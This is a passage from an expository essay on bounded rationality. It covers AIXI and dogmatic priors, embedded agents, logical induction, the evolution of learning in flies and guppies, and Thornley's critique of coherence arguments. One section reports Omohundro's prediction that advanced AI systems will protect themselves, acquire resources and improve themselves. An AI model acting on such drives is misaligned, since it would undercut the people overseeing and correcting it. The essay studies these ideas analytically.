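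Suppose the commuter records the traffic on 101 every Friday, and that an 8-bit program produces jams by coin flip while a 20-bit program produces a jam every second Friday. The coin-flip program starts out 2^12 = 4,096 times as probable as the alternating one. If the jams do alternate, each Friday halves its relative probability. The two programs are equally probable after 12 Fridays, and after 20 the alternating program is 256 times as probable. A 30-bit program that alternates for a year and then stops fits the same data, but it stays 1/1,024 as probable as the 20-bit program until the year is over.

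AIXI makes its predictions this way and plans with them as in Omohundro's formula. No computer can carry out the calculation exactly, because some programs run forever without producing another perception and no general method can identify all of them. A computer can raise its estimate of ξ toward the true value by running more programs for longer, but it can't determine how far below the true value the estimate still is.

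Choosing an action is harder still, because the agent has to compare two such estimates. If two actions are equally good, which estimate is higher may keep changing forever. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, note that no procedure is guaranteed to settle eventually on AIXI's action, even if we don't need to know when it has settled. Such a procedure exists for an agent that accepts any action within a small margin ε (epsilon) of the best.

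An agent can do nearly as well as possible in the long run without an explicit model of every environment. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) introduces an agent that predicts the total reward, rather than the perceptions, that will follow each action. Its performance eventually comes within ε of the best possible, but that guarantee puts little limit on how many mistakes it makes first.

### Running every short program

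Hutter also designed a computable version, AIXItl, which limits programs to l bits in length and to running time t per cycle. Each program proposes an action and estimates the reward it will earn. AIXItl first searches for proofs that particular programs never overestimate this reward. Then, in every cycle, it runs the programs with such proofs and takes the action with the highest estimate.

This takes time of order t × 2^l per cycle. If programs are limited to 100 bits, about the length of a 13-letter word, there are roughly 10^30 of them. If each runs for a microsecond, one action takes about 40 million billion years, and every extra bit allowed doubles that time.

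Hutter shows that AIXItl is more intelligent, by his own measure, than any agent limited to time t and length l. But AIXItl uses about 2^l times as much time as those agents, and a different program might do better given the same amount. Russell and Subramanian's designer chooses a program only once, while AIXItl compares programs again before every action.

### How a bad prior ruins an agent

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. This matters little for pure prediction, because any general-purpose language can run another language's programs by adding a translator of fixed length. Changing the language therefore adds at most a fixed number of errors when the true sequence is deterministic. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proved that AIXI has no such guarantee.

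Their main example is a "dogmatic" prior. Choose any computable policy, such as always taking 280. Now add an environment that behaves exactly like the ordinary mixture ξ as long as the agent follows this policy, and gives a reward of 0 forever after the first deviation. Leike and Hutter give this environment a weight of ½ and the original mixture a weight of ε/2. While the agent obeys, both make identical predictions, so no observation can change their relative weights. The agent continues to believe in the punishment with probability

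$$\frac{1/2}{1/2+\varepsilon/2}=\frac{1}{1+\varepsilon}.$$

With ε = 0.01, this is about 99%. On a scale from 0 to 1, the agent then estimates that deviating is worth at most 0.0099, so it follows the policy as long as it expects to earn more than 0.01 by doing so. The agent reasons perfectly from its prior and may take 280 for the rest of its life.

In a task that rewards correct predictions of binary digits, a dogmatic prior can keep AIXI on a policy that gets only every third digit right, while flipping a coin would get half of them right. Leike and Hutter also construct a prior that makes an agent with a fixed lifetime indifferent between all policies. They conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence that depends on the choice of language.

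One could object that nobody would choose such a language, and the prior that makes every policy look equal does need an odd one, in which every program is at least as many bits long as the agent's lifetime has steps. The dogmatic language is harder to dismiss based on translator length, because with ε = 0.01 it needs only seven extra bits to run any program from the ordinary language. Translating in the other direction takes more bits, but a limit on translator length still requires someone to choose a reference language. Markus Müller tried to find a natural set of weights for languages, based on how easily each simulates the others, and found that no stable set exists.

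More exploration can overcome a dogmatic prior. Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp adds deliberate exploration, and its average performance approaches the optimum in every computable environment, whatever the language. But BayesExp has to try actions it considers very likely to be disastrous. It could also satisfy the criterion by falling into a trap, since every action is optimal once the agent's actions no longer make any difference.

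### Problems that are easier to solve

Most tasks are far more regular than computable environments in general. In a Markov decision problem, the next state depends only on the current state and action, and the agent can see the state. If utility is also a sum of rewards, the agent can plan backward from the last step and store one value for each state.

Suppose that each sensation in the ten-sensation world reveals one of ten states. For every step, the agent has to consider 400 combinations of 10 states, 4 actions and 10 possible next states. The work grows in proportion to the number of steps, so ten steps take about 4,000 operations, compared with 10^17 for the direct method.

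Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that a computer can solve known problems of this kind in time polynomial in the number of states. They also showed that when the agent can't see the state, planning over a limited number of steps is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Most computer scientists believe that no polynomial-time method exists for such problems, though nobody has proved it.

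Hidden states make planning harder because the best action can depend on the whole history of actions and observations. With four actions and three possible observations at each step, there are 12^10, or about 62 billion, histories of ten steps. If there are ten hidden states, the agent can summarize each history as a set of ten probabilities, one for each state, but different histories may lead to different probabilities.

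A problem can be hard even when the agent can see the state it is in. A world described by 100 yes-or-no facts has 2^100 states, so even a method that takes only one operation per state would take too long. Knowing a problem's structure can protect an agent against a bad prior. Leike and Hutter note that if an agent knows it is in a Markov problem where it can always get from any state to any other, its performance approaches the optimum as it looks further ahead.

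### Uncertainty about unfinished calculations

Standard probability theory assumes that an agent knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. The digits of π follow from its definition, so the probability that the trillion-trillionth decimal digit is 7 must be either 0 or 1. A limited agent that hasn't calculated the digit would sensibly assign a probability of 10%. A chess program does something similar when it estimates a 60% chance of winning with perfect play on both sides, since the rules already determine the result. The theory behind full rationality does not allow such estimates, although meta-reasoning depends on them.

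In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed the logical induction criterion, a standard for beliefs that treats them as prices in a market.

- Each day the reasoner sets a price between 0 and 1 for mathematical statements. A share in a statement pays 1 if the statement is true.
- A separate process slowly publishes proofs.
- A trader is any polynomial-time procedure for buying and selling shares at these prices.
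- A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay below some fixed limit while its possible gains grow without limit, counting every outcome that the published proofs haven't ruled out.

The reasoner satisfies the criterion if no such trader can exploit it. Suppose it prices "this digit of π is 7" at 0.20 for each new digit. A trader that sells one share in each of 1,000 statements collects 200 and, if about a tenth of the digits are 7, pays out about 100. The trader would exploit the reasoner by repeating this indefinitely, with bets small enough to limit its losses. The price therefore has to approach 0.10, as long as no fast procedure can find a pattern in the digits.

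Garrabrant and colleagues gave an algorithm that meets the criterion, so this standard, unlike AIXI's prior, is computable. But the algorithm is far too slow to use, and its guarantees mostly concern the long run, so the prices may be poor over any fixed period. The criterion also covers only beliefs, so an agent would need a further theory to turn the prices into actions.

### An agent inside the world it predicts

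Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to a person playing a video game. The player watches the screen and presses buttons, but nothing in the game can rewrite the player's brain. A real agent runs on hardware that its surroundings can damage and that the agent may be able to change, the complication Omohundro acknowledged in his formula.

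An agent that is part of its world can't hold a complete model of that world. A computer with a terabyte of memory has 2^(8 trillion) possible memory states. A world that contains this computer and a single coin has at least twice as many possible states, so the computer can't have a different memory state for each one. Adding memory doesn't help, since the new memory is part of the world too. The agent has to leave out details or rely on regularities.

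An agent that tries to predict itself faces a further problem. If it predicts its next action and then always does the opposite, no definite prediction can be right. AIXI avoids this problem by leaving itself out of the environments it considers. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that AIXI considers only computable environments but is itself incomputable, so it can't consider a world that contains itself or another AIXI. If it meets another AIXI, its predictions may never become accurate.

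The most direct repair is to apply Solomonoff's prior to the agent's own actions as well as its perceptions. Wyeth and Hutter studied this idea in an environment that copies each action back as the reward, and proved that for some sequence of actions, the agent never reliably learns to predict the copy. However, their proof lets an adversary choose the actions, and they don't know whether the agent's own policy would ever produce such a sequence. If the agent rescales its predictions so that they add up to 1, it learns every deterministic environment, but it is not known whether this extends to environments with chance.

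Another approach uses a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about the output of programs, including programs that consult the same device. It avoids contradiction by answering at random in borderline cases. For example, if a program asks whether it will output 1 more than half the time and then does the opposite, random answers allow it to output 1 exactly half the time. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) proves that a computer can approximate such an oracle for programs with any finite set of outputs. The approximation eventually settles on each answer, but doesn't indicate when it has. Wyeth and Hutter consider this a promising approach, but the agents that use it still have unlimited computation, so it isn't clear how they would treat self-improvement.

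Meulemans and colleagues use reflective oracles, and a new alternative to them, to model agents that are part of what they predict. Each agent holds beliefs about whole universes, which are programs that produce both the agent's actions and its perceptions. They prove that these universes can include other agents of the same kind. If an agent gives the true universe any positive weight, its predictions along its actual history become accurate.

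Predicting oneself can also change which action looks best. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, suppose each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. If an agent expects its opponent to make the same choice with probability p, cooperating has an expected payoff of 3p and defecting has an expected payoff of p + 5(1 − p). Cooperating is better when p is above 5/7, or about 71%. This calculation treats the agent's choice as evidence about the opponent's. Supporters of causal decision theory reject it because the agent's choice doesn't cause the opponent's.

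The new agents share the earlier agents' problem with priors, perhaps in a worse form. One of them may treat deviating from its policy as evidence that it lives in a bad universe, and so never deviate. Meulemans and colleagues also construct a case in which an agent that looks a fixed number of steps ahead never settles on the best response to its own beliefs, even though its prior includes the true universe. The theory still requires impossible computation, and no one yet knows whether neural networks trained in the usual way can approximate such predictions.

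### Can an agent reach the last stage?

Ordinary designs can achieve full rationality on small tasks. The nine responses on the grid do, and so does a perfect tic-tac-toe program. A laptop can also find the best policy for a known Markov decision problem with a few thousand states.

With a computable utility function and prior and a fixed number of steps, full rationality takes a finite amount of computation, though it may be more than any real machine could supply. With Solomonoff's prior, no finite amount is enough, and a closer approximation isn't necessarily better. An agent that approximated AIXI with a dogmatic prior would only become better at following a bad policy. For an agent inside its world, it isn't clear what unlimited computation would mean, since every addition to the agent changes the world it has to predict.

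Full rationality is therefore best understood as a standard relative to a chosen task and prior, which some agents can meet and others can only approach. Designers rarely choose a universal prior. Hibbard notes that engineers designed most of the world model in Google's self-driving car of 2014, including its maps. The engineers' knowledge made the problem manageable, but an agent that is fully rational relative to their prior can still be wrong about a road that has changed.

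## Returns to computation and why simple organisms persist

An agent that is far from fully rational may still be the best one to build, because the benefit of more computation may not justify the extra resources. Omohundro's utility-resource curve plots the best achievable expected utility against computational resources. The curve never falls, since whatever shapes the agent can leave spare resources unused, and it levels off at full rationality. He expects it to be usually concave, meaning that each extra unit of computing adds less utility than the one before. He reasons that the first units capture the gross structure of an environment and later ones only add nuances.

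If so, a shaper should keep adding computation until the utility gained from one more unit equals the utility lost by adding it. The mail sorter's three-second network already fit this rule, because a fourth second would have raised its accuracy by less than the added penalty.

### Two niches

Suppose an animal with r units of computing earns 10(1 − e^(−r)) in a simple niche and 10(1 − e^(−r/4)) in a complex one. Both niches offer at most 10, but the complex one takes four times as much computing to get equally far. At price p per unit, the best amounts satisfy

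$$10e^{-r}=p\qquad\text{and}\qquad 2.5e^{-r/4}=p,$$

unless even the first unit earns less than p, in which case the best amount is zero.

| Price per unit | Best r, simple niche | Best r, complex niche |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.0 | 6.4 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 3.7 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 0 |

Whether a complex environment favors a more sophisticated animal depends on how many resources each unit of computing uses. When a unit uses few, the animal in the complex niche does best with a larger brain than the animal in the simpler niche. Above about 1.6 per unit, the animal in the simpler niche has the larger brain. Above 2.5, the animal in the complex niche does best with no computing at all, because its first unit would bring in less than it uses.

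A shaper with a fixed amount of computation faces the same problem, even with no stated penalty for each unit used. If it has 6 units to divide between the two niches, it should put about 2.3 in the simple one and 3.7 in the complex one. At that split, one more unit would add about 1 to the payoff in either niche. If it has only 1 unit, it should put all of it in the simple niche.

Omohundro uses this rule to explain why creatures of very different intelligence persist side by side. He suggests that in a simple enough niche, resources may be better used on an insect with a tiny brain than on a mammal with a big one. But natural selection doesn't divide a shared pool of resources between insects and mammals. Each lineage fuels its brain with the food it finds, and small-brained insects persist as long as bigger-brained variants of the same insect don't leave more offspring. This weaker explanation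 is enough to account for their persistence, and biologists can test it by breeding such variants.

### Slow starts

Returns to computation would be concave if every improvement to a design were useful on its own and took the same amount of computing. A good shaper would install the most valuable improvement first, then the next most valuable, so each gain would be smaller than the last. The argument fails when improvements are useful only in combination.

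A combination lock is the extreme case. Suppose a four-digit code opens a box worth 10, and the agent gets one try, guessing any digits it hasn't stored. Storing two digits earns 0.1 on average, storing three earns 1, and storing all four earns 10, so each digit adds about ten times as much as the one before. If each stored digit subtracts 2 from the payoff, the full code leaves a net gain of 2. But a shaper that added one digit at a time, stopping when the next digit would add less than it subtracts, would never add the first. If the deduction per digit rose from 2.4 to 2.6, the best number of digits to store would drop from four to zero.

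The first improvements in information often bring little benefit too. The driver from the earlier example prefers 280 unless the radio gives a good reason to take 101. The driver would ignore a radio that is right 50% or even 55% of the time, so it would be useless. Its reports affect the choice only when they are right more than 57% of the time. After that, each percentage point saves 0.14 minutes per trip, up to 6 minutes for a perfect radio. If each point of accuracy above 50% cost the driver the equivalent of 0.1 minutes per trip, the driver should buy a perfect radio or none.

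In 1984 the economists Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz proved that, under certain smoothness conditions, the marginal value of information starts at zero, even for an agent that can adjust its action by small amounts. Suppose an agent has to guess a number that is equally likely to be +1 or −1, and loses the square of its error. With no information, it guesses 0 and loses 1. With a signal that is right 55% of the time, it should guess 0.1 in the direction of the signal, which reduces its expected loss only to 0.99. The signal is a tenth of the way from chance to certainty but gives a hundredth of the benefit of a perfect signal.

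Their result has exceptions. If the driver thought the chance of a jam was exactly one third, the two roads would be equally good, and even a slightly informative radio would help. Their theorem is about information rather than computation, but the result of a computation works much like a signal for an agent that can't predict it.

A defender of concavity can reply that a shaper may randomize. If it gives half its agents the full code and half of them nothing, the average agent stores two digits and earns 5, far more than the 0.1 that two digits earn alone. In general, with U as the original curve, the shaper can reach an average of

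$$\bar U(r)=\max\left[qU(r_1)+(1-q)U(r_2)\right],\qquad qr_1+(1-q)r_2=r,$$

where a fraction q of the agents get budget r₁ and the rest get r₂. This curve replaces any slow start with a straight line, and it is always concave. For the lock, every digit on the line is worth 2.5, so the shaper correctly buys at a price of 2.

The reply works for a shaper that makes many agents and cares about their average. It also works for a single agent that can save computation on one decision and use it on another, as the Go program did with its simulations. It doesn't help a shaper with one agent whose memory is strictly limited.

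Randomizing also doesn't help a shaper that can only compare similar designs, as natural selection mostly does. *A neural network model for the evolution of learning in changing environments* describes this difficulty in a simulation of foraging animals that give up feeding time to learn. When a population starts with random neural networks, learning brings no benefit at first, so the time spent on it can evolve toward zero and get stuck there, even where learning would eventually be beneficial. The researchers avoided this by fixing the number of learning episodes at 20 for the first 10,000 generations. When they then let the number evolve for another 50,000 generations, learning persisted in a wide range of environments.

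### The price of learning in fruit flies

The human brain makes up about 2% of an adult's weight and uses about 20% of the body's energy at rest, according to Kawecki's *Evolutionary Ecology of Learning*. Those figures measure the brain's total energy use, but the allocation rule depends on what an organism would gain and lose by having slightly more brain. Selection experiments come closer to measuring that.

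In *Experimental evolution of learning ability in fruit flies*, Mery and Kawecki (2002) bred flies for 51 generations under conditions meant to favor learning. The flies could lay eggs on orange or pineapple medium, one of which contained bitter quinine. Three hours later they got fresh plates of both fruits without quinine. The researchers bred the next generation only from eggs laid on these plates, on the fruit that had not been bitter. They alternated which fruit was bitter between generations, so a fixed preference for one fruit would not help.

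The original population showed no detectable learning in this test, but all the selected populations did within about two dozen generations. They learned faster than unselected controls and still preferred the right fruit after three hours, whereas the controls lost most of their response within one hour. They were also better at a different task, associating airborne odors with violent shaking.

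The flies had the genes to learn better, so a lack of suitable mutations can't explain why they hadn't done so in the wild. Kawecki suspects that improved learning has drawbacks. The best evidence is in Mery and Kawecki's *A fitness cost of learning ability in Drosophila melanogaster* (2003). They raised larvae from each population alongside larvae of a white-eyed strain, with so little food that fewer than half survived. Control flies made up about 80% of the survivors when raised with the white-eyed strain, while flies selected for learning made up only about 55% when raised with it. Crosses between the selected populations ruled out inbreeding as the cause.

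Better learners also aged faster. Females' lives were 15% shorter than those of controls, and males' were 10% shorter. The trade-off also worked in reverse. In *Learning ability and longevity*, Burger, Kolß and colleagues (2008) found that flies bred for long life learned almost 40% less well when young. Kawecki doubts that this matters much in nature, where flies rarely live long enough to age, and considers larval competition more important. In another experiment, flies bred to survive on poor food also learned less well as adults.

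The selected flies did no worse on other traits. Under good conditions, selected and control flies developed equally fast, grew to the same size, were equally likely to survive from egg to adult, and laid equally many eggs when young. Learning ability did not trade off with resistance to parasitic wasps either.

In these experiments, learning ability puts a larva at a disadvantage whether or not it ever uses that ability as an adult. With such a penalty on unused capacity, more computing can leave a design worse off. Mery and Kawecki (2004), in *An operating cost of learning in Drosophila melanogaster*, looked for a separate penalty on use. They put 50 males and 50 females from each of five lines of good learners and five unselected lines in a cage with quinine on one of the fruits. They alternated the bitter fruit daily, so the flies had to keep relearning. Matching cages got the same treatment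 without quinine.

After about 12 of the experiment's 24 days, good learners that had to keep learning began to lay fewer eggs than their relatives in the matching cages. The unselected lines showed no such decline, which suggests that quinine alone did not cause it. However, only two of the five lines of good learners showed a statistically significant decline, and one showed none. By the last three cycles, the lines that still learned well had the largest drops in egg-laying, with a correlation of −0.93, though five lines are very few for such an estimate.

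Mery and Kawecki couldn't establish the mechanism. Learning may use energy that would otherwise go into eggs. Or conflicting memories may have made both fruits seem unsuitable to the flies, so they held back their eggs. If so, the same lines should lose both learning and egg-laying, but Mery and Kawecki found the opposite pattern. They also considered greater sensitivity to quinine, but thought it unlikely because the selected flies had also become better at learning from sugar rewards.

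These drawbacks may not apply to other insects. *What are the costs of learning?* describes parasitoid wasps that were bred for fast learning within 10 generations and whose brains were no larger than those of control wasps. The paper also compares lifespan, fat reserves, body size and reproduction, and its full title reports only modest trade-offs. So the drawbacks of better learning seem to vary with the species and the kind of learning. The fly experiments are convincing evidence of drawbacks, but they don't measure what a wild fly would gain from better learning, so they can't show that learning ability in wild flies stops at the point where gains and losses are equal.

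### When learning pays

Whether learning is better than a fixed preference depends on the environment. Suppose orange is the better place for flies to lay eggs in a fraction f of generations, where f is at least one half. A fly that always chooses orange is right with probability f, and one that follows its own experience is right with probability r. If mistakes in either direction are equally bad, learning is better when r − f is greater than the fitness lost to learning itself, measured on the same scale.

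Let f be how often the best fixed response is right. If experience is right 80% of the time, learning does better than the fixed response when f is 0.5 but worse when f is 0.9, even if learning carries no fitness penalty. Mery and Kawecki's selection regime alternated the fruits, so f was 0.5.

Dunlap and Stephens (2009), in *Components of change in the evolution of learning and unlearned preference*, complained that there were few hard facts about how learning evolves. Dunlap's thesis, *Change and reliability in the evolution of learning and memory* (Dunlap-Lehtilä, 2009), supplied some from an experiment that varied both how reliable experience was and how constant the best action was for 30 generations of fruit flies. The combination of the two determined whether learning or non-learning evolved, as the rule above would suggest.

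In a second experiment, Dunlap and Stephens (2014, *Experimental evolution of prepared learning*) bred flies for 40 generations with either odor or color as the reliable warning. The flies evolved to learn better about whichever one had been reliable. The environment in which the flies evolved therefore affected what they learned best as well as how much they could learn. Learning can also evolve as a more general ability, since Mery and Kawecki's flies improved at a task they had never encountered. A single axis of computational resources doesn't capture this difference between specialized and general learning.

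There are still few direct tests. Dunlap, Austin and Figueiredo (2019), in *Components of change in the evolution of learning in theory and experiment*, describe a consensus that the predictability and timescale of change are crucial, but point out that "change" has different meanings in different models, which makes the models' predictions hard to compare.

### Larger brains in guppies

Alexander Kotrschal and colleagues bred guppies for large or small brains relative to body size. In 2013 they reported that after two generations, the large-brained and small-brained lines differed by about 9% in relative brain size. Large-brained females did better on a test of telling apart different numbers of symbols. But large-brained fish had smaller guts, by about 20% in males and 8% in females, and produced 19% fewer offspring in their first brood.

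The smaller guts fit the idea that animals meet the high energy needs of brain tissue by using less energy on other organs. The evidence that larger brains improve cognition is weaker. The biologists Susan Healy and Candy Rowe questioned whether one test of this kind showed better cognition, since fish could differ in motivation or in what they noticed. The experiment comes close to what the allocation rule requires, because it changes brain size slightly and measures both a gain and a loss, but it measures them in different units. Comparing them would require converting a score on a number test into surviving offspring, and that conversion would depend on the predators and food in the guppies' stream.

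### Losing a nervous system

If computation uses resources, lineages should lose it when it stops being useful. Selection can reduce learning ability quickly. The New York Times (2014) reported an experiment by Hollis and Kawecki on fruit flies, whose males normally search for mates on rotting fruit and fight off rivals. After a few dozen generations of enforced monogamy, which removed that competition, the flies had become worse at learning. The experiment doesn't establish that their brains became simpler.

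Myxozoans, microscopic parasites of fish and worms, lost much more. Zoologists long classified them as single-celled organisms, but genetic comparisons now place them among the cnidarians, the group that includes jellyfish and corals. Their spores still carry capsules much like a jellyfish's stinging capsules. Myxozoans lack the nerve cells and gut that other cnidarians have, so their ancestors must have lost both. In 2015 Chang and colleagues found that one species has a genome of only about 22.5 million DNA bases, among the smallest known in any animal.

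Inside a host, food is plentiful and there is little need to hunt, so the benefit of nerve cells presumably doesn't justify the energy they use. But the myxozoans' whole bodies shrank, and a lineage might lose its nerves as a side effect of becoming tiny. The myxozoans are good evidence that evolution can move down the sequence of stages, but weaker evidence that it did so in their case because computation uses energy.

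### Omohundro's examples

Omohundro finds natural examples along his sequence: viruses respond directly to stimuli, bacteria can store learned information, and advanced animals with nervous systems deliberate.

The label "stimulus-response" describes many viruses fairly well, but not those that use memory. After the virus lambda enters a bacterium, it either multiplies and bursts the cell or inserts its DNA into the cell's own and goes dormant. The dormant state can last for many cell generations, until DNA damage triggers the switch back. This amounts to one bit of memory, the same addition that solved the maze with identical junctions. In 2017 Erez and colleagues described related viruses that release a small molecule during each infection. When the molecule has built up, later viruses tend to go dormant, so the surroundings store a rough count of recent infections.

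The evidence from bacteria supports Omohundro, though it makes his stages less distinct. *E. coli* swims toward food by comparing the current concentration with that of a few seconds earlier, which it records as chemical tags on its receptors. This short memory tracks a changing quantity but doesn't build a lasting estimate. Many bacteria also keep short pieces of DNA from viruses that have attacked them, usually in the order of the attacks, and use them to recognize the same virus later. They pass this record on when they divide. Although bacteria have no neurons, the record looks more like episodic memory than a running average.

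Not every animal with a nervous system can deliberate, but deliberation doesn't seem to require a large brain. The jumping spider *Portia* hunts other spiders and has a brain about the size of a pinhead. In 1997 Michael Tarsitano and Robert Jackson placed these spiders within sight of prey that only one of two walkways led to. To get to either walkway, a spider had to climb down and lose sight of the prey. The spiders usually took the correct walkway, even when this meant first moving away from the prey or passing the start of the wrong one.

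A direct response to the current view would not produce this behavior. The spider has to choose a route before setting off and remember something about it on the way. It is less certain whether the spider predicts the results of each route. Tarsitano and Richard Andrew later recorded where the spiders looked, and found that they scanned along the walkways and tended to turn back when they came to a gap. The spiders might be able to choose correctly just by looking mostly at the unbroken route and then heading for whatever they had looked at most. By the standard that Bush and colleagues applied to the Sokoban agent, a future route clearly influences the spider's actions, but the evidence that the spider evaluates alternatives is indirect.

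If *Portia* does plan, it may manage with a small brain by working slowly, examining one part of the scene at a time instead of holding all of it in memory. It has time to do this because it can sit still while its prey stays in a web.

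## Whether competition pushes agents toward rationality

In Omohundro's account, natural selection affects how much computing an organism can support. He argues that it also makes the organism's choices more consistent, as economic competition does for companies. His best-known predictions about AI build on this argument. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), he expects advanced systems of any design to protect themselves, acquire resources and improve themselves, unless something explicitly counteracts these tendencies.

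The argument has four steps:

1. An agent whose choices fit no utility function and no set of probabilities can lose resources and gain nothing by its own standards.
2. Rivals discover these losses and profit from them, or the agent discovers them by examining itself.
3. Natural selection, or the agent's own repairs, removes the faults.
4. An agent with no such faults left maximizes expected utility.

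### Three dollars a lap

Omohundro illustrates the losses with an agent that prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley. Suppose each trip costs $1 and the agent thinks every move is worth the price. Starting in Palo Alto, it pays $1 to reach San Francisco, $1 to reach Berkeley and $1 to get back to Palo Alto. It is then back where it started with $3 less and ready to leave again, so with $300 it can make 100 laps.

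A money pump is a series of trades like this, each acceptable to the agent, that is certain to leave it worse off. The agent can waste its money even without a rival, but a driver who sells rides has a reason to look for such customers.

Inconsistent probabilities lead to similar losses. An agent might put the chance of a jam on Freeway 101 at 40% and the chance of no jam at 70%. It would pay up to $4 for a ticket worth $10 if there is a jam, and up to $7 for a ticket worth $10 if there isn't. At those prices, the two tickets cost $11 in total and bring in $10 whether or not there is a jam. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book.

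The three-town cycle is less dangerous to an agent that looks ahead. Suppose it knows that there will be three offers and that refusing one ends the series. In San Francisco, it can predict that if it accepts a ride to Berkeley, it will then pay for another to Palo Alto and end up there having spent $3 in total. It prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, so it stays, having paid $1 for a move it wanted. However, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson's 2022 book on money pumps describes other series of trades that can exploit even agents that know every offer in advance.

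An agent that wants to repair its preferences also has to choose which one to reverse, and nothing in the original preferences determines that choice. Reversing any one of the three breaks the cycle, but each reversal makes a different town the favorite. The argument therefore implies that the repaired agent will rank the towns consistently, but not what the ranking will be.

### The bird and the bumper

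When Omohundro was younger, a male bird mistook its reflection in the shiny bumper of his family's car for a rival. It flew at the bumper for hours and came back every day for a month. Natural selection had not removed this mistake because birds had not evolved among shiny bumpers. If they had, males that ignored bumpers would have left more offspring.

Omohundro (2009) argues in *AGI-08 Talk* that evolution and economic competition put pressure only on faults that competitors are currently exploiting. He says a self-improving system would also look for faults that nobody has exploited yet, and would remove them all if this didn't take too many resources.

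Suppose the agent with the three-town cycle has $300 to lose and estimates a 1% chance that anyone will ever exploit the cycle. Its expected loss is $3, so a repair that uses more than $3 worth of computing isn't worth making. An agent with limited resources should therefore keep some of its faults, and self-improvement may stop well short of full rationality.

Preference cycles may be among the easier faults to repair. Omohundro points out that a system loses little by storing its preferences as a utility function, which makes cycles impossible. With 1,000 possible outcomes, a separate preference for each pair takes 499,500 entries, while a utility function takes 1,000 numbers. Making all of an agent's probabilities consistent is much harder, since that means working out every logical consequence of its beliefs.

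### Choosing without ranking

The last step of the argument assumes completeness, which means that for any two outcomes, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. A utility function requires this because it gives every outcome a number, and of any two numbers, either one is larger or they are equal. At a workshop in November 2007, Omohundro defended the assumption by arguing that an agent may face a choice between any two outcomes and "has to make a choice."

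In *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley replies that an agent can choose between two things without ranking them. Someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album might simply pick one. We can test whether they are indifferent by adding a dollar to one option. A person who is indifferent between two pots of $10 will take whichever pot gets the extra dollar, but a dollar added to the egg might not settle the choice between the egg and the album. Thornley calls this a preferential gap.

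Now suppose an agent has a gap between San Francisco and Berkeley. It prefers neither town to the other, and this stays true if being in San Francisco means having $1 less. But it prefers being in San Francisco to being there with $1 less. No utility function can represent these preferences. Berkeley would need the same utility as San Francisco, and also the same utility as San Francisco with $1 less. San Francisco would then have the same utility with or without the dollar, although the agent prefers to have it.

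These preferences contain no cycle. According to Thornley, the mistake goes back to *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (Omohundro, 2007), which assumes that preferences without cycles must form a complete ranking.

A gap in an agent's preferences can still lead to a loss. The agent starts in San Francisco and is offered a free ride to Berkeley, which it may accept because it doesn't prefer San Francisco. It is then offered a ride back for $1, which it may also accept because it doesn't prefer Berkeley to San Francisco with $1 less. If it accepts both offers, it has paid $1 to end up where it started.

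However, the agent's preferences allow it to refuse either trade. Thornley suggests a simple policy: never choose anything you consider worse than an option you have already turned down. An agent that has left San Francisco would then refuse to pay $1 to return. It stays in Berkeley, which is not worse by its own standards than where it began. Thornley proves that this policy never makes an agent act against its preferences, provided that:

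- its strict preferences are transitive, so that if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it prefers X to Z
- it knows in advance which trades it will be offered
- it can predict its later choices and take them into account

The policy requires memory as well as foresight. An agent that has just left San Francisco should refuse the $1 ride, while one that has always lived in Berkeley may accept it. Both are in the same place and have the same offer, so a stimulus-response system that senses only its location and the offer can't follow the policy.

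In 2023 the philosopher Sami Petersen developed a more general rule along these lines. Roughly, the agent compares whole plans, rules out any that is worse than another it could have followed from the beginning, picks any of the rest, and sticks to it.

| Plan | Result | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in San Francisco | San Francisco | Yes |
| Take the free ride and stay | Berkeley | Yes |
| Take the free ride, then pay to return | San Francisco with $1 less | No, because staying is better |

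Thornley argues that no theorem derives expected-utility maximization solely from the avoidance of strategies that are worse than an available alternative, a narrower claim than his title may suggest. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem starts from four assumptions about preferences, including completeness. Dutch book arguments restrict an agent's beliefs but not its preferences. The complete class theorem does concern such strategies, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

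One commenter on Thornley's essay answered with a short theorem about an agent that has a price for every possible move, positive if it would pay to make the move and negative if it would demand payment. If the agent would pay $1 to go from Palo Alto to San Francisco and $1 to go from there to Berkeley, it can avoid a money pump only by demanding at least $2 to return from Berkeley to Palo Alto. The theorem is correct, but it assumes complete preferences, as the commenter acknowledged, because the agent has a price for every move. He considered Thornley's definition of a coherence theorem odd, but agreed that such theorems can't by themselves show that an AI system will have goals.

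### Agreeing in advance

John Wentworth and David Lorell gave a different reply to Thornley in 2023. They treat an agent with incomplete preferences as a committee in which each member can veto a trade, and argue that the members can do better by making an agreement in advance. (This fits a remark by Omohundro that irrational behavior in a whole system often comes from a conflict between parts that are each rational.)

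The three towns can illustrate the idea. An agent in Palo Alto judges towns by pay and by quiet, and has no exchange rate between the two. Tomorrow it will receive one of these offers, with equal probability:

| Offer | Change in pay | Change in quiet |
|---|---|---|
| Move to San Francisco | +3 | −1 |
| Move to Berkeley | −1 | +3 |

If either standard can veto a move, the agent refuses both offers and gains nothing. If it commits today to accepting whichever offer comes, it can expect to gain 1 in pay and 1 in quiet on average, so refusing both is worse by both standards. An agent that added the two scores would also accept both offers.

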